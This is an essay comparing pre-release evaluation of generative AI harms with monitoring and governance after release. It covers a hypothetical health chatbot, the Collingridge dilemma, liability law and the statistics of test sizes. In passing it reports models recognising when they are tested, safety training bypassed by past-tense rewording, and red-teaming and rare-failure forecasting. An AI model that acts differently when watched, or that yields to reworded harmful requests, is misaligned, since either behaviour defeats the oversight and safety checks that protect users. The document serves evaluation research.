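# Predicting the harms of generative AI before release, or monitoring and governing them afterwards

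## The two approaches and the dispute between them

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or video after learning patterns from a large amount of existing material. Some of its output harms people, as when a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, an image generator makes a sexual picture of someone who never agreed to it, or a text generator drafts a convincing scam. Before a system is released, developers and governments can try to find out which harms it will cause and how often, through tests, user trials or written impact assessments. Any such attempt is predictive evaluation. Developers and governments can also monitor the system once it is in use, hold someone accountable for it, and give the people it affects a say in how it runs.

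Few people want to rely on only one of these approaches, but they disagree about how to divide effort between them. Some researchers argue that harm depends so much on who uses a system, and where, that evaluation before release will never predict it well. They would shift money and attention towards governing systems in use. The obvious objection is that monitoring finds a harm only after it has happened to someone.

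Harm here means damage to people or society. Risk is the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. An incident is a recorded event in which harm occurred or nearly did. Because unrecorded harm doesn't count as an incident, a short list of incidents can mean either that a system is safe or that records are poor.

### A health chatbot before release

One hypothetical product is a chatbot that tells members of the public, based on the symptoms they describe, what might be wrong and whether to see a doctor. In *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) set out how a developer might evaluate a very similar product. All but two of them work at Google, which sells such systems.

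The team starts by listing who will use the chatbot, what they want from it and what harm could occur at each step. The chatbot might miss the warning signs of an emergency, so that a person who needs a hospital stays at home. It might also overreact and frighten someone who is well. Making the chatbot more cautious reduces the first kind of failure but increases the second. The list should also cover unintended uses, such as relying on the chatbot for decisions it was never meant to support.

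The team then tests the model on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, much like a medical licensing exam. A benchmark is cheap to run thousands of times, but its questions may have been in the model's training data, and exam questions are quite unlike the messages a worried parent would send. So the team also collects free-text answers, has a second AI model grade them against written rules, and asks clinicians to review a smaller number. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues grade safety separately from accuracy because a correct answer can still be dangerous, for example if it gives someone precise facts that help them harm themselves.

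In red teaming, testers deliberately try to make the system produce harmful or forbidden output, for instance by posing as a patient who insists that his chest pain is only indigestion. In a field test, ordinary people use the chatbot in realistic conditions. A company that already runs an older chatbot can also use deployment simulation, in which the new model answers real conversations from the older model's use and the company forecasts the new model's behaviour from the replies. All of these methods rely on the assumption that the model behaves the same way under test as it will later. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, undermines that assumption. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use.

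Finally, somebody decides whether to release the product. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues want clinicians and developers to agree on the passing marks for each product according to its clinical risk, rather than use a universal cut-off. Instead of choosing between full release and none, a developer can run the chatbot silently alongside human staff, try it in a few clinics, or widen access in stages.

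The developer usually does most of this work, because it has the model, the staff and the access. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) give developers the main responsibility for testing what a system can do. They think the company that builds a product on the system is best placed to study how people interact with it, while governments and other outsiders are often better placed to study effects on society.

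### The same chatbot after release

Once the chatbot is public, the team learns what people ask it. Users describe symptoms in slang, ask on behalf of a child, and change how they write as they get used to it. Monitoring is the repeated measurement of a system after release, through usage logs, automated detectors, incident reports or field studies. The developer might run a detector that flags any conversation where a user mentions crushing chest pain and the reply contains no advice to seek urgent help. Doctors would then read a sample of the flagged conversations.

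Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues think that waiting for complaints and serious accidents is unlikely to be enough. A user whom the chatbot wrongly reassured may never learn that the reassurance was wrong, and so may never complain. Logs end with the conversation, so unless somebody links them to health records, they don't show who ended up in hospital. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) divides the available information into data on where companies have built a model into products, how people use those products, and impacts and incidents. It describes practice as inconsistent and rarely standardised, with unresolved questions about privacy.

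Monitoring only produces knowledge. Accountability is an arrangement in which an identified party must explain what a system did, correct it and bear consequences. Participatory governance gives the public or affected communities a part in deciding how a system is built, used or restricted. Each can exist without the others, though people tend to mention them together. A company may log every conversation without being accountable to anyone. A court may make a company pay for a harm the company never measured. A patient panel may meet every month without seeing any data or having the power to change any code.

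Different groups also run monitoring, accountability and participation. The developer or the clinic that deploys the chatbot normally does the monitoring, since they hold the logs. Accountability requires someone outside the company, such as a regulator, a court or an independent auditor. Participation involves patients' groups and community bodies, though a government or a company often convenes them and sets the agenda.

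A British inquiry shows how easily participation can be reduced to supplying monitoring data. The MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), a review under the UK medicines regulator, gathered views through public dialogues, large surveys and a call for evidence. People told it that they wanted accountability to stay clear and somebody to act on their concerns. *Our response to the National Commission recommendations on safe adoption of AI*, from the patient-safety investigator HSSIB, then said that patients must be able to influence governance by having easy routes to raise concerns and share experiences. Such routes mainly provide monitoring data, and they become participation when the people who raise concerns also help to decide what happens next.

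The developer can then correct the chatbot by rewriting its instructions, retraining it, adding a filter, barring it from certain topics or withdrawing it.

### The Collingridge dilemma

People have long worried about whether correction comes in time, and David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the worry its standard form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life people can change it easily, but they know too little about its social effects to know what to change. Later the effects are plain, but by then "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Croy, 1996, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*). Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed its design and use, but nobody could foresee smog or lead in petrol. Decades later everybody could see these problems, but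 societies had arranged themselves around driving.

A technology becomes hard to change because other technologies come to depend on it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, adds that groups with an interest in its survival form around it. The health chatbot would become hard to change in the same way if clinics closed their telephone lines and rebuilt their appointment systems around its advice. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which early rules may be useless or harmful, but waiting for conclusive evidence leaves people unprotected.

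Collingridge thought prediction was hopeless but some control was still possible. He advised people to make decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that they can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and undo it at little expense. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, point out that he also wanted continued scrutiny of established technologies and a larger role for people whom decision-makers usually leave out. His position is therefore close to that of present-day advocates of governing systems in use. Genus and Stirling add that he never explained how to decide who counts as affected, or how such people would gain real influence.

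Croy has a more damaging objection. Making mistakes easy to correct costs money, and nobody can judge how much to spend without at least roughly predicting how frequent and serious the mistakes will be. In 1908 nobody could have priced a system for monitoring air pollution from cars, because nobody knew there was anything to monitor. The chatbot's chest-pain detector likewise exists only because someone imagined that failure beforehand. Monitoring can reveal surprises, but people still have to choose where to look, which is why relying on correction alone seems to me inadequate.

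The dilemma is less severe for software because, as Weidinger and colleagues note, developers can update it after release, at some cost. This applies to a chatbot that runs on the company's own servers, but not to an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, since the developer cannot recall the copies.

### Governance first, or both together

In *Troubling Taxonomies in GenAI Evaluation*, Berman, Cooper and colleagues (2024) argue for a governance-first approach. They propose shifting effort from evaluating potential harms to monitoring and governing systems in use, on the grounds that social impacts depend on context, are hard to measure on a common scale and involve questions of power. Stakeholders or governments would lead, and affected communities would deliberate on how to balance competing impacts. Berman, Cooper and colleagues claim only that evaluation in advance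 "may not be as effective", and they still see tests and lists of harms as useful once representative bodies exist to use them. They call the paper a provocation and leave practical recommendations out of its scope.

Weidinger and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, make much the same observation, that an output can be harmless or harmful depending on who receives it, where and for what purpose. A wrong drug dose is harmless as a plot detail in a novel but dangerous coming from the health chatbot. They draw the opposite conclusion about effort, and want evaluation to take in more context. Their framework has evaluators examine what a system can do, then how people behave when they use it, then how it affects institutions and society. They also insist that evaluation will never be complete, because testing by definition misses unforeseen failures. It therefore needs to be combined with monitoring,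 a log of incidents and quick redress for people who are harmed. They still want evaluation to begin early, because the cost of fixing a hazard tends to rise steeply as a system matures.

Both papers keep the tests and want monitoring. They disagree about what should come first and, more sharply, about who decides. Berman and his co-authors object to developers acting as arbiters of which harms count. Weidinger and her co-authors leave developers with much of the work, but want the larger value judgements to rest on legitimate public processes. The dispute is not simply between industry and its critics, since one of the governance-first authors, Ben Hutchinson, works at Google Research.

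Release in stages makes the two approaches even harder to separate. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) treats evaluation before and after release as one continuum, and British policy for medical AI is moving that way. According to the UK government's *Independent commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*, the commission wants the regulator to grant new models something like a learner driver's plates. The models would work under close supervision until they had proved safe in real use, and monitoring would continue throughout their life. Robinson (2026) reported in *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation* that in October the government accepted all 44 of the commission's recommendations.

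### The gap between tests and use

The need for monitoring after release depends on how badly tests before release predict harm. The *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, uses the term "evaluation gap" for the finding that performance in these tests does not reliably predict a system's usefulness or risk in real use. Bengio and colleagues attribute the gap partly to flawed benchmarks, many of which do not measure the ability they are meant to, because a model can use a shortcut to pick the right multiple-choice answer. Even a valid score does not show how different people will use a system or what the consequences will be. Nor can anyone list every possible failure beforehand. For example, researchers have bypassed a model's safety training just by rewording a harmful request in the past tense.

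Two of the studies that Bengio and colleagues cite are relevant to the health chatbot. In one, researchers trained language models to sound warm and empathetic, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice or endorsing false beliefs. Their benchmark scores barely differed from those of more reliable models. The researchers found these errors by experiment, and a developer could have run a similar experiment before release, so Bengio and colleagues go a little too far when they infer that some harms surface only in deployment. The other study covered more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting and found that models with strong benchmark results still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous replies. The size of this sample does not show the base rate, which is how often a behaviour or harm occurs among all uses.

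*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) reports the same disconnect in 28 deployments across education, healthcare, software engineering and law, but its evidence is that systems with high scores failed to help people, which is different from harming them. All this evidence counts most against benchmarks, the cheapest kind of predictive evaluation, and much less against field tests or deployment simulation.

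### What would show that either approach works

One measure of prediction is the share of actual harms that evaluators foresaw. Suppose that the chatbot's evaluators listed 20 possible harms, and that a year of use revealed 10 harms, six of them on the list. The evaluators foresaw 60 per cent of what happened. They should also have got the frequencies roughly right. Agreement between a test result and what observers later find in real use is called predictive validity. The 14 warnings that did not come true are harder to score. Some were false alarms, and some of the harms may still occur. Others never occurred because the developer read the warning and fixed the fault, but a simple count would record those warnings as mistakes too.

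The equivalent measure for monitoring is the share of actual harms that it detects. Monitoring data alone cannot provide this figure, because they leave out the harms that the monitoring missed. Doctors would have to read a random sample of all conversations, including those that the detector did not flag. If they found 40 conversations in which the AI had missed an emergency, and the detector had flagged 10 of them, it would be catching a quarter. This figure would still count bad replies rather than injured people. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) similarly cautions that detectors for psychological risk in conversations identify patterns in the AI's behaviour, and that only separate long-term studies can show which patterns lead to harm.

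Time to correction comes directly from Collingridge. It should run from the first harm until the fix reaches users. If it starts at the first complaint, a developer that notices nothing for a year and then repairs the fault in a day appears quick.

The reduction in harm matters most and is the hardest to establish. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute distinguishes harms (damage already done) from hazards (possible future harm), and warns that removing hazards one component at a time may not reduce harm at all. It gives the example of Hurricane Katrina, after which attention to the broken levee led to a $14.5 billion flood-control system, although weakened public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the deaths. Similarly, the developer could halve the number of emergencies its chatbot misses and still save few people if those who now receive the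 warning cannot get to a doctor.

Bengio and colleagues find only limited evidence that current risk management works in the real world, and attribute this partly to the lack of incident reporting and monitoring. Better evidence requires comparing what happened after a measure was introduced with what would have happened without it. One way is to release the corrected chatbot in some regions a few months before others, and compare late diagnoses and emergency admissions between them during those months.

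## Arguments about whether harm that depends on context can be predicted

The argument for putting governance first is about the nature of harm rather than the quality of today's tests, so if it is right, better tests will help only a little.

Berman and colleagues start from taxonomies, the lists of possible harms that evaluators consult when deciding what to test. Researchers have written separate taxonomies for language models, image generators, speech generators and AI agents. Berman and colleagues argue that organising harms by technology makes the technology look like the main cause of harm and the developer look like the main party who should deal with it. It also puts quite different things side by side, such as trust in the media and ownership of creative work, as though a developer could trade one off against the other.

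They offer three premises instead: social impacts are indeterminate and specific to an application and its context; some impacts are incommensurable, meaning no common scale can rank them; and choosing what to measure is an exercise of power.

### Impacts that depend on the application

A model affects people only once somebody builds it into a product and puts it to use in a particular place. Berman and colleagues infer from this that predictions about social impact are "difficult and unverifiable" and that any list of harms will be incomplete.

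Harm that depends on context is hard to predict, and generative AI makes it harder. Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, compare it with older systems such as software that scores loan applicants. Such software has one task, so evaluators can hold back some past cases whose outcomes they know, run the software on them and count its errors. The same language model, however, may write children's stories, draft legal documents and produce computer code, and companies then change its behaviour with their own instructions and further training. Wang and colleagues therefore criticise SB 1047, a vetoed California bill that would have made developers assess before release whether a model could cause or materially enable critical harm. Much of the answer depends on what other people later do with the model.

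Forecasts can fail even for a system with a single task. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* gives the example of the Epic sepsis model, hospital software that predicts which patients will develop a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model missed 67 per cent of cases and raised alerts for 18 per cent of patients, despite strong results in internal validation. But a hospital can check for this sort of failure by running the software on its own patients' records before relying on it.

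"Unverifiable" is a stronger claim than "difficult", and many harms can be verified. For example, anyone with the logs can check a forecast that a chatbot will give a dangerous reply in one conversation out of 10,000. The word better describes slow, diffuse effects, such as the link between social media and teenage eating disorders, which Weidinger and colleagues mention. People suspected that link long before they had evidence for it. Monitoring can't easily verify such effects either, because so much else changes in teenagers' lives over the same years, so the fact that an impact is unverifiable is no reason to prefer monitoring to prediction.

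"Indeterminate" presumably means more than "unknown". The effect of chatbots on homework depends partly on what schools decide to do about them, and many schools have not decided, so no test of a model can determine what the effect will be. An evaluator could still make conditional forecasts, one for schools that ban chatbots and one for schools that teach with them.

Berman and colleagues also briefly suggest that lists of impacts could be organized by social setting rather than by technology. A list of what can go wrong in a maternity ward or a benefits office would still help predict harms, probably better than one for a technology.

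### Impacts without a common scale

Berman and colleagues use language as an example of incommensurable impacts. Developers want their models to work in many more languages, including Indigenous ones, because they think everyone should be able to use technology in their first language. Evaluators therefore measure how much worse a model performs in one language than in another, and an obvious way to narrow the gap is to collect more data in the language where it performs worse. However, some Australian Aboriginal and Māori communities put more weight on managing their cultural knowledge, including language data, so that they can pass it from one generation to the next. They may lose control of that data if it is used to improve the model's score. There is no agreed way to weigh fewer errors against less control, and Berman and colleagues think the decision needs leadership from the community.

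They are probably right about who should decide, but this is not an argument against prediction. A developer could estimate how far another 100 hours of recordings would reduce errors, and the community could explain beforehand what it stood to lose. The community's leaders would want to know both before they answered.

The decision about the recordings comes before training, and once a company has trained a model on them and released it, monitoring can only document the loss. The example therefore supports giving communities authority early, not moving effort from before release to afterwards.

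### Who chooses what to measure

Standard evaluation methods reflect the values of the people who designed them. Berman and colleagues compare AI evaluation with environmental review, where cost-benefit analysis dominates and assessors therefore express the worth of the environment in money.

Weidinger and colleagues accept most of this. They write that evaluators make value judgements when they pick a harm, choose a measure for it and decide which score is safe enough. In their survey of tests known to them by October 2023, for example, they found 83 evaluations of representation harms, in which a system stereotypes or misrepresents a group of people. Several of the bias tests covered only binary gender or skin colour and left out age, religion, disability, nationality and social class. These omissions need not have been deliberate, since researchers tend to reuse existing tests.

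People who monitor systems make the same kinds of choices, such as which conversations a detector will flag, which categories a complaint form will offer and who may read the logs. Berman and colleagues would answer that stakeholders or governments should lead the monitoring, but those groups could equally well choose the tests. Whether the public knows enough to do either is an old question, which Walter Lippmann and John Dewey argued over in the 1920s.

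Berman and colleagues say only that evaluation before release may work less well than governance and monitoring. The "may" is necessary because their premises describe the limits of evaluation but include little about how well monitoring would work.

### Expected harm as a sum over contexts

A little arithmetic shows more exactly what context does to a forecast. For one kind of harm, the expected harm from a single use of a model is

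H = Σ P(c) × P(o | c) × P(d | o, c)

Here c is a context, o is the harmful kind of output and d is damage. For each context, the evaluator multiplies the share of uses in that context by the chance of the output there and the chance that the output does damage there. The evaluator then adds up the results to get H.

Suppose one model runs both a fiction-writing tool and a health chatbot, and sometimes gives a wrong drug dose. The figures below are invented and cover a million conversations that mention a dose.

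| | Fiction tool | Health chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Share of conversations | 90% | 10% |
| Chance of a wrong dose | 5% | 1% |
| Chance that a wrong dose injures someone | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 50 |
| Wrong doses | 45,000 | 1,000 |
| Expected injuries | 0.45 | 20 |

The health chatbot causes nearly all the injuries, though the fiction tool produces nearly all the errors. A developer that tests the model on its own with dosage questions measures only the chance of a wrong dose, and measures it well only if the questions resemble those people really ask.

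The model is wrong in 4.6 per cent of the million conversations. If the developer halves the errors in fiction, that rate falls to 2.35 per cent, but expected injuries fall only from 20.45 to about 20.2. If the developer instead changes nothing and the health chatbot becomes more popular, rising to 20 per cent of conversations, the overall error rate drops to 4.2 per cent because the chatbot makes fewer errors than the fiction tool. Expected injuries, however, almost double to 40.4.

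Some other harms depend little on context. A sexual picture of a real person made without their consent does damage in almost any setting, so the rate at which an image generator produces such pictures on request is a fairly good guide to the harm. Evaluators would still need to know how many people will request them.

If injuries differ in seriousness, each term needs a fourth factor for severity. Incommensurability then becomes a problem, because the terms can't be added without a common unit. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* faces the same problem in its proposal for measuring benefits. It proposes recording what changes for each user, goal and setting separately, and treating any single total as a convenience for reporting that can hide failures.

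### Four reasons why a forecast can fail

Evaluators may not know the mix of uses, which is the first factor in the formula, but better tests can tell them a good deal more about it. A company with an older product has logs of what people ask, and other companies can map the steps that a user might take towards a goal. Weidinger and colleagues suggest starting with the riskiest uses, though they warn that imagined uses cannot replace a study of real ones. A release to a few thousand people also gives some evidence about the mix. These methods help less when a new ability attracts a new kind of user, or when people download the model and run it where the developer has no logs.

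Evaluators may also not know how people will respond to an output. Experiments can measure quick reactions before release. For example, one set of studies that Weidinger and colleagues cite found that people believed synthetic misinformation more readily in video than in text, which a test of factual accuracy alone would not have shown. Slow reactions are harder to study. Loneliness from heavy use, if it occurs, might appear only after months and between conversations, and few companies will delay a release that long.

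Some harms haven't occurred to anyone, so any estimate of total harm leaves them out. Testers from many backgrounds will find some of them through open-ended probing but can never prove they have found them all, so better methods can't answer this part of the governance-first argument.

People may also disagree about whether something is a harm at all. Some parents think a chatbot helps a 15-year-old by answering questions about contraception, while others think it does harm. Even a perfect test of how often the chatbot answers such questions would not reduce this disagreement, so the parents need a legitimate way to reach a decision.

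### Objections to relying on correction

Evaluators can make a useful forecast even when they know a rate only as a range. In the dosage example, suppose they know only that the health chatbot's share will be between 5 and 20 per cent, and that a wrong dose there will injure someone between 1 and 4 per cent of the time. Their forecast then runs from about 5 to about 80 injuries per million conversations. A company that would accept no more than one injury per million can already tell that the risk is too high. If it would accept 30, it can't yet tell, but it knows which two rates to investigate. The forecast is unreliable if the evaluators make up the ranges.

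The objection that monitoring reveals faults only after they have caused harm is stronger in some cases than in others. The imaginary chatbot gives 50 wrong doses for every injury, so a pharmacist who read many of its replies every day might notice the fault before it hurt anyone. If almost every bad output does damage, the fault will probably go unnoticed until someone has been harmed.

Wang and colleagues generally want regulators to focus on what people do with AI rather than on the models themselves. They make an exception for catastrophic or irreversible harm, such as the use of AI to build a biological weapon, because remedies after the event may be inadequate. They compare this to nuclear safety, where regulators restrict access to materials and impose detailed safety rules on plants in advance.

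They also point out that such catastrophes have little or no historical record, so it is almost impossible to give a precise probability. Prediction is therefore weakest where correcting the harm afterwards would help least. This leaves a case for precaution, which Wang and colleagues would limit to dangers that are severe, plausible and attributable to the technology. They would also require that rules about uses have proved impractical, and that the benefits of restricting the technology outweigh the harm.

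Monitoring also needs a list of problems to look for, as the chest-pain detector did, so it can easily miss the same problems that evaluators missed. This objection is weaker for open channels, such as a complaints line or a doctor who reads conversations at random, because they can reveal problems that nobody had listed. That seems the best reason to monitor even a system that has passed every test.

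### Safety rules in advance or liability afterwards

Economists who study law have long compared two ways of making companies careful. A regulator can impose safety rules before a company acts, or a court can make the company pay for the harm it does. This comparison partly overlaps with the one between testing and monitoring, because safety rules depend on some forecast of harm and liability is one of the main forms of accountability.

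Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, argues that the choice between liability and regulation depends on whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm in full, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. He concludes that societies have on the whole chosen sensibly, leaving ordinary accidents mainly to liability and regulating serious hazards to health and the environment.

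For chatbot makers, two of these considerations tend to favour liability over regulation. The company usually knows more than a regulator about its model and its users, although a health authority may know far better than a software company how often a patient with chest pain is having a heart attack. Liability also costs less to run for low-risk products, because courts act only when somebody sues, whereas a regulator would have to write and enforce rules for thousands of uses that never hurt anyone.

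Whether a company can pay for harm depends on the company and on the harm. A large developer can compensate one injured patient, and probably several thousand, but no company could pay for an epidemic. A start-up that has built an app on the developer's model may have almost no money.

The strongest argument for rules in advance is that companies may escape lawsuits. Patients who never learn that the chatbot misled them will neither complain nor sue. Those who do find out face a legal obstacle, because courts mostly limit liability to harm that the defendant could have foreseen. Wang and colleagues observe that the law does not hold telephone makers responsible for crimes organised by telephone, and they expect courts to be similarly reluctant to hold the makers of general-purpose models liable. If different companies train the model, adapt it and sell the app, a court may also be unable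 to separate their contributions to the harm.

The governance-first argument has a problem, because the more convincingly its supporters show that nobody could have foreseen a harm, the easier they make it for the company to avoid paying for it. A written list of foreseeable harms, drawn up before release, would help a victim show that the company should have known.

*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) models part of the comparison mathematically. A company spends x on care, which lowers the probability p(x) of an accident causing harm h. Society does best when x + p(x)h is as small as possible. A company that faces only liability minimises x + p(x) × q × min(h, y), where q is the chance that its victims sue and y is the value of what it owns. The company therefore spends too little whenever q is below 1 or y is below h.

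In a hypothetical example, two companies each have a 1/(1 + x) chance of an accident, where x is the company's spending on safety in millions of pounds. An accident would do £100 million of harm at the company that makes a homework helper and £400 million at the one that makes a health chatbot. The best level of spending is £9 million for the homework helper and £19 million for the health chatbot. If victims sue four times in five and both companies can pay, liability alone leads them to spend about £8 million and £17 million. A regulator who cannot tell the companies apart must set one standard based on the average risk, about £15 million, which is too much for the homework helper and too little for the health chatbot.

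Using both methods works better. The regulator can lower the standard to £9 million, the right amount for the homework helper, because fear of lawsuits will keep the health chatbot's maker spending £17 million. The advantage disappears if liability is too weak. If each company owned only £50 million, neither would voluntarily spend much more than £5 million, and the regulator would have to return to a £15 million standard for both.

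*Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson, 1990) also recommends using both liability and safety regulation, but for another reason. Under negligence, a company pays only if it took less care than the law required, and the paper supposes that the company does not know in advance how much care a court will demand. According to a 1987 version by Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen, a company that is only slightly unsure takes too much care, because a little extra greatly improves its chance of avoiding liability. A company that has almost no idea takes too little, because extra care barely changes its chances. Their example of great uncertainty was genetic engineering, then a new technology. A chatbot maker is probably in much the same position, at least until courts have decided enough cases to set a standard.

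A minimum standard set in advance corrects the shortfall. It should be lower than it would be without liability, because the standard and liability together push the company towards the right level of care. Where a company would already be too careful, a minimum standard makes matters worse. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment on *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, found that the argument needed a mild additional assumption, which they supplied. A minimum standard also depends less on prediction. A regulator can require a health chatbot to recognise the signs of a heart attack without forecasting every harm the chatbot could cause.

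Berman and colleagues object to cost-benefit analysis because it expresses harm in money, and all these models do the same. The difficulty arises even with physical injury, because money can only partly compensate for death or serious injury. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* shows that in such cases negligence liability alone is inefficient when potential victims can affect their own exposure to the risk, and that the best policy may add safety rules. Compensating a community that has lost control of its language data is even harder, and the obvious safeguard is to require the company to ask the community before recording.

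## What the size of a test or a monitor allows it to detect

Even if every prompt in a test came from real use, the test could miss a harm because it was too small. Suppose a developer gives a model 520 prompts, the number in AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, and gets no harmful replies. The model may never give one, or it may give them too rarely for 520 prompts to produce one.

### The rule of three

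If each reply has a chance p of being harmful, and the replies are independent of one another, the chance of n harmless replies in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After n clean trials, the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate is therefore about 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained this "rule of three" to doctors in 1983, in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

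For 520 prompts the bound is about 0.58 per cent, or one reply in 173. A behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 replies is far below that. It would occur 0.05 times on average in a test of this size, and about 95 per cent of such tests would not find it at all. In 100 million conversations after release, it would occur about 10,000 times.

Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 prompts with no failures, and measuring a low rate precisely takes many more. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) gives the example of a failure that occurs once in 100,000 trials. Estimating that rate with a standard error of a tenth of its value takes about 10 million trials.

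The same arithmetic applies after release. A doctor who reads 3,000 random conversations from the health chatbot and finds nothing wrong can rule out only rates above 1 in 1,000. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, searched about 700,000 real ChatGPT conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour. They calculated that they could rule out only those more common than about 1 in 35,000, partly because they assumed their automated audit might need ten examples to detect a new kind. A slightly rarer kind could still occur nearly 3,000 times in 100 million conversations.

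### How much a clean result proves

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how far a clean result should change someone's mind. Kaur compares two hypotheses, one that the model's harm rate is some unacceptable p and the other that it is only half of that. The likelihood ratio is the chance of a clean result under the first hypothesis divided by its chance under the second:

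Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way, and a smaller ratio favours the safer hypothesis. With 520 prompts and a p of 1 per cent, the ratio is 0.07, so a clean result divides the odds of the higher rate by about 14. If p is 1 in 1,000, the ratio is 0.77. If p is 1 in 10,000, it is 0.97, and a clean result is almost no evidence.

Solving for n gives the required test size, roughly 2 ln(1/Λ)/p. At a failure rate of 1 per cent, halving the odds takes 138 prompts (the exact formula gives 137.6). Kaur's other figure for that rate, 299 prompts, is the number needed to give a model that fails 1 per cent of the time less than a 5 per cent chance of passing without failing, which is the rule of three in reverse.

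Kaur concludes that existing tests are large enough to detect common harms. Seven of the eight test sets in the audit have at least the required 299 prompts. Detecting a harm that occurs at a rate of 1 in 1,000 requires 2,995 prompts, but the largest set has 2,100.

Kaur then supposes that nobody can afford more than 100,000 prompts. A clean result on a test of that size halves the odds only if the harm rate in question is above about 1.4 in 100,000. Halving the odds is a weak standard, since someone who started at 50 per cent would still see a one-in-three chance of the higher rate. Cutting the odds tenfold requires a rate above about 4.6 in 100,000. The limit on prompts is only an assumption about budgets, and Williams and colleagues at OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations. Ten times as many trials would lower both thresholds tenfold, but they would still be too high for a one-in-a-million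 catastrophe.

Kaur also argues that for common harms a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure. This is true but a little misleading, because a single failure also favours the safer hypothesis here. A test of 520 prompts should produce about five failures if the failure rate is 1 per cent, and between two and three if it is 0.5 per cent, so a single failure is more likely at the lower rate.

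Kaur works at the research lab of apisec, a company that sells security testing and so benefits when people buy more of it. The mathematics is elementary, as Kaur acknowledges, and anyone can check it.

### Prompts that resemble each other

All these figures assume independent trials. Test writers often make many prompts by rewording a few templates, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Kaur applies a standard correction from survey statistics, which divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between replies to the same template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.58 per cent to roughly 2 per cent.

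Monitoring has the same weakness. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) lists conversation history among the things that make observations dependent, so forty messages from one patient about the same chest pain do not count as forty independent trials.

A clean result also applies only to prompts like those in the test. Kaur compared the prompts in two benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were about three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. Ordinary users may well see fewer failures than the test suggests, because its writers chose prompts to provoke failures, but attackers may see more. Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to compare with the benchmarks.

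Red teaming can produce stronger evidence from far fewer trials. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a red-team campaign succeeds against 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of safe ones. If the campaign fails against a model, the odds that the model is unsafe drop by a factor of nine. Achieving the same drop with fixed prompts would take about 4,400 of them at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. But if the campaign also succeeds against 85 per cent of safe models, a failure lowers the odds by a factor of only 1.5. Developers can measure the success rate against unsafe models by running the campaign on a model they know to be dangerous, though Kaur writes that almost none publish it.

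Red teaming does not measure how often a failure will occur in use. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Fixing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while fixing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. Similarly, a red team's long list of successful attacks could matter less than one ordinary error that users meet every day.

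### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

A model can answer the same question differently each time. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this variation to forecast failures that a test did not produce. They estimate the probability that each query would draw out a harmful reply, rather than recording only whether it did. The few queries with the highest probabilities often carry much of the risk, and the highest probability rises in a fairly regular way as the number of queries grows. The team, most of whom worked at Anthropic, fits a line to the ten highest estimates from the test and extends it to larger numbers of queries.

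Suppose, with invented figures, that the worst of 100 queries has a 10⁻⁶ chance of producing the behaviour and the worst of 1,000 has a 10⁻⁴ chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and the method assumes the same reduction with each further tenfold increase in queries. The worst of 10,000 queries would then produce the behaviour about once in 460 attempts, and the worst of 100,000 about once in 60. A developer could forecast these rates even though no query in the test had produced the behaviour.

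Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72 per cent of forecasts of the worst query's probability were that close. Of these forecasts of the worst query, 34 per cent were too low, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. A forecast within a factor of ten can still be up to ten times too high or too low.

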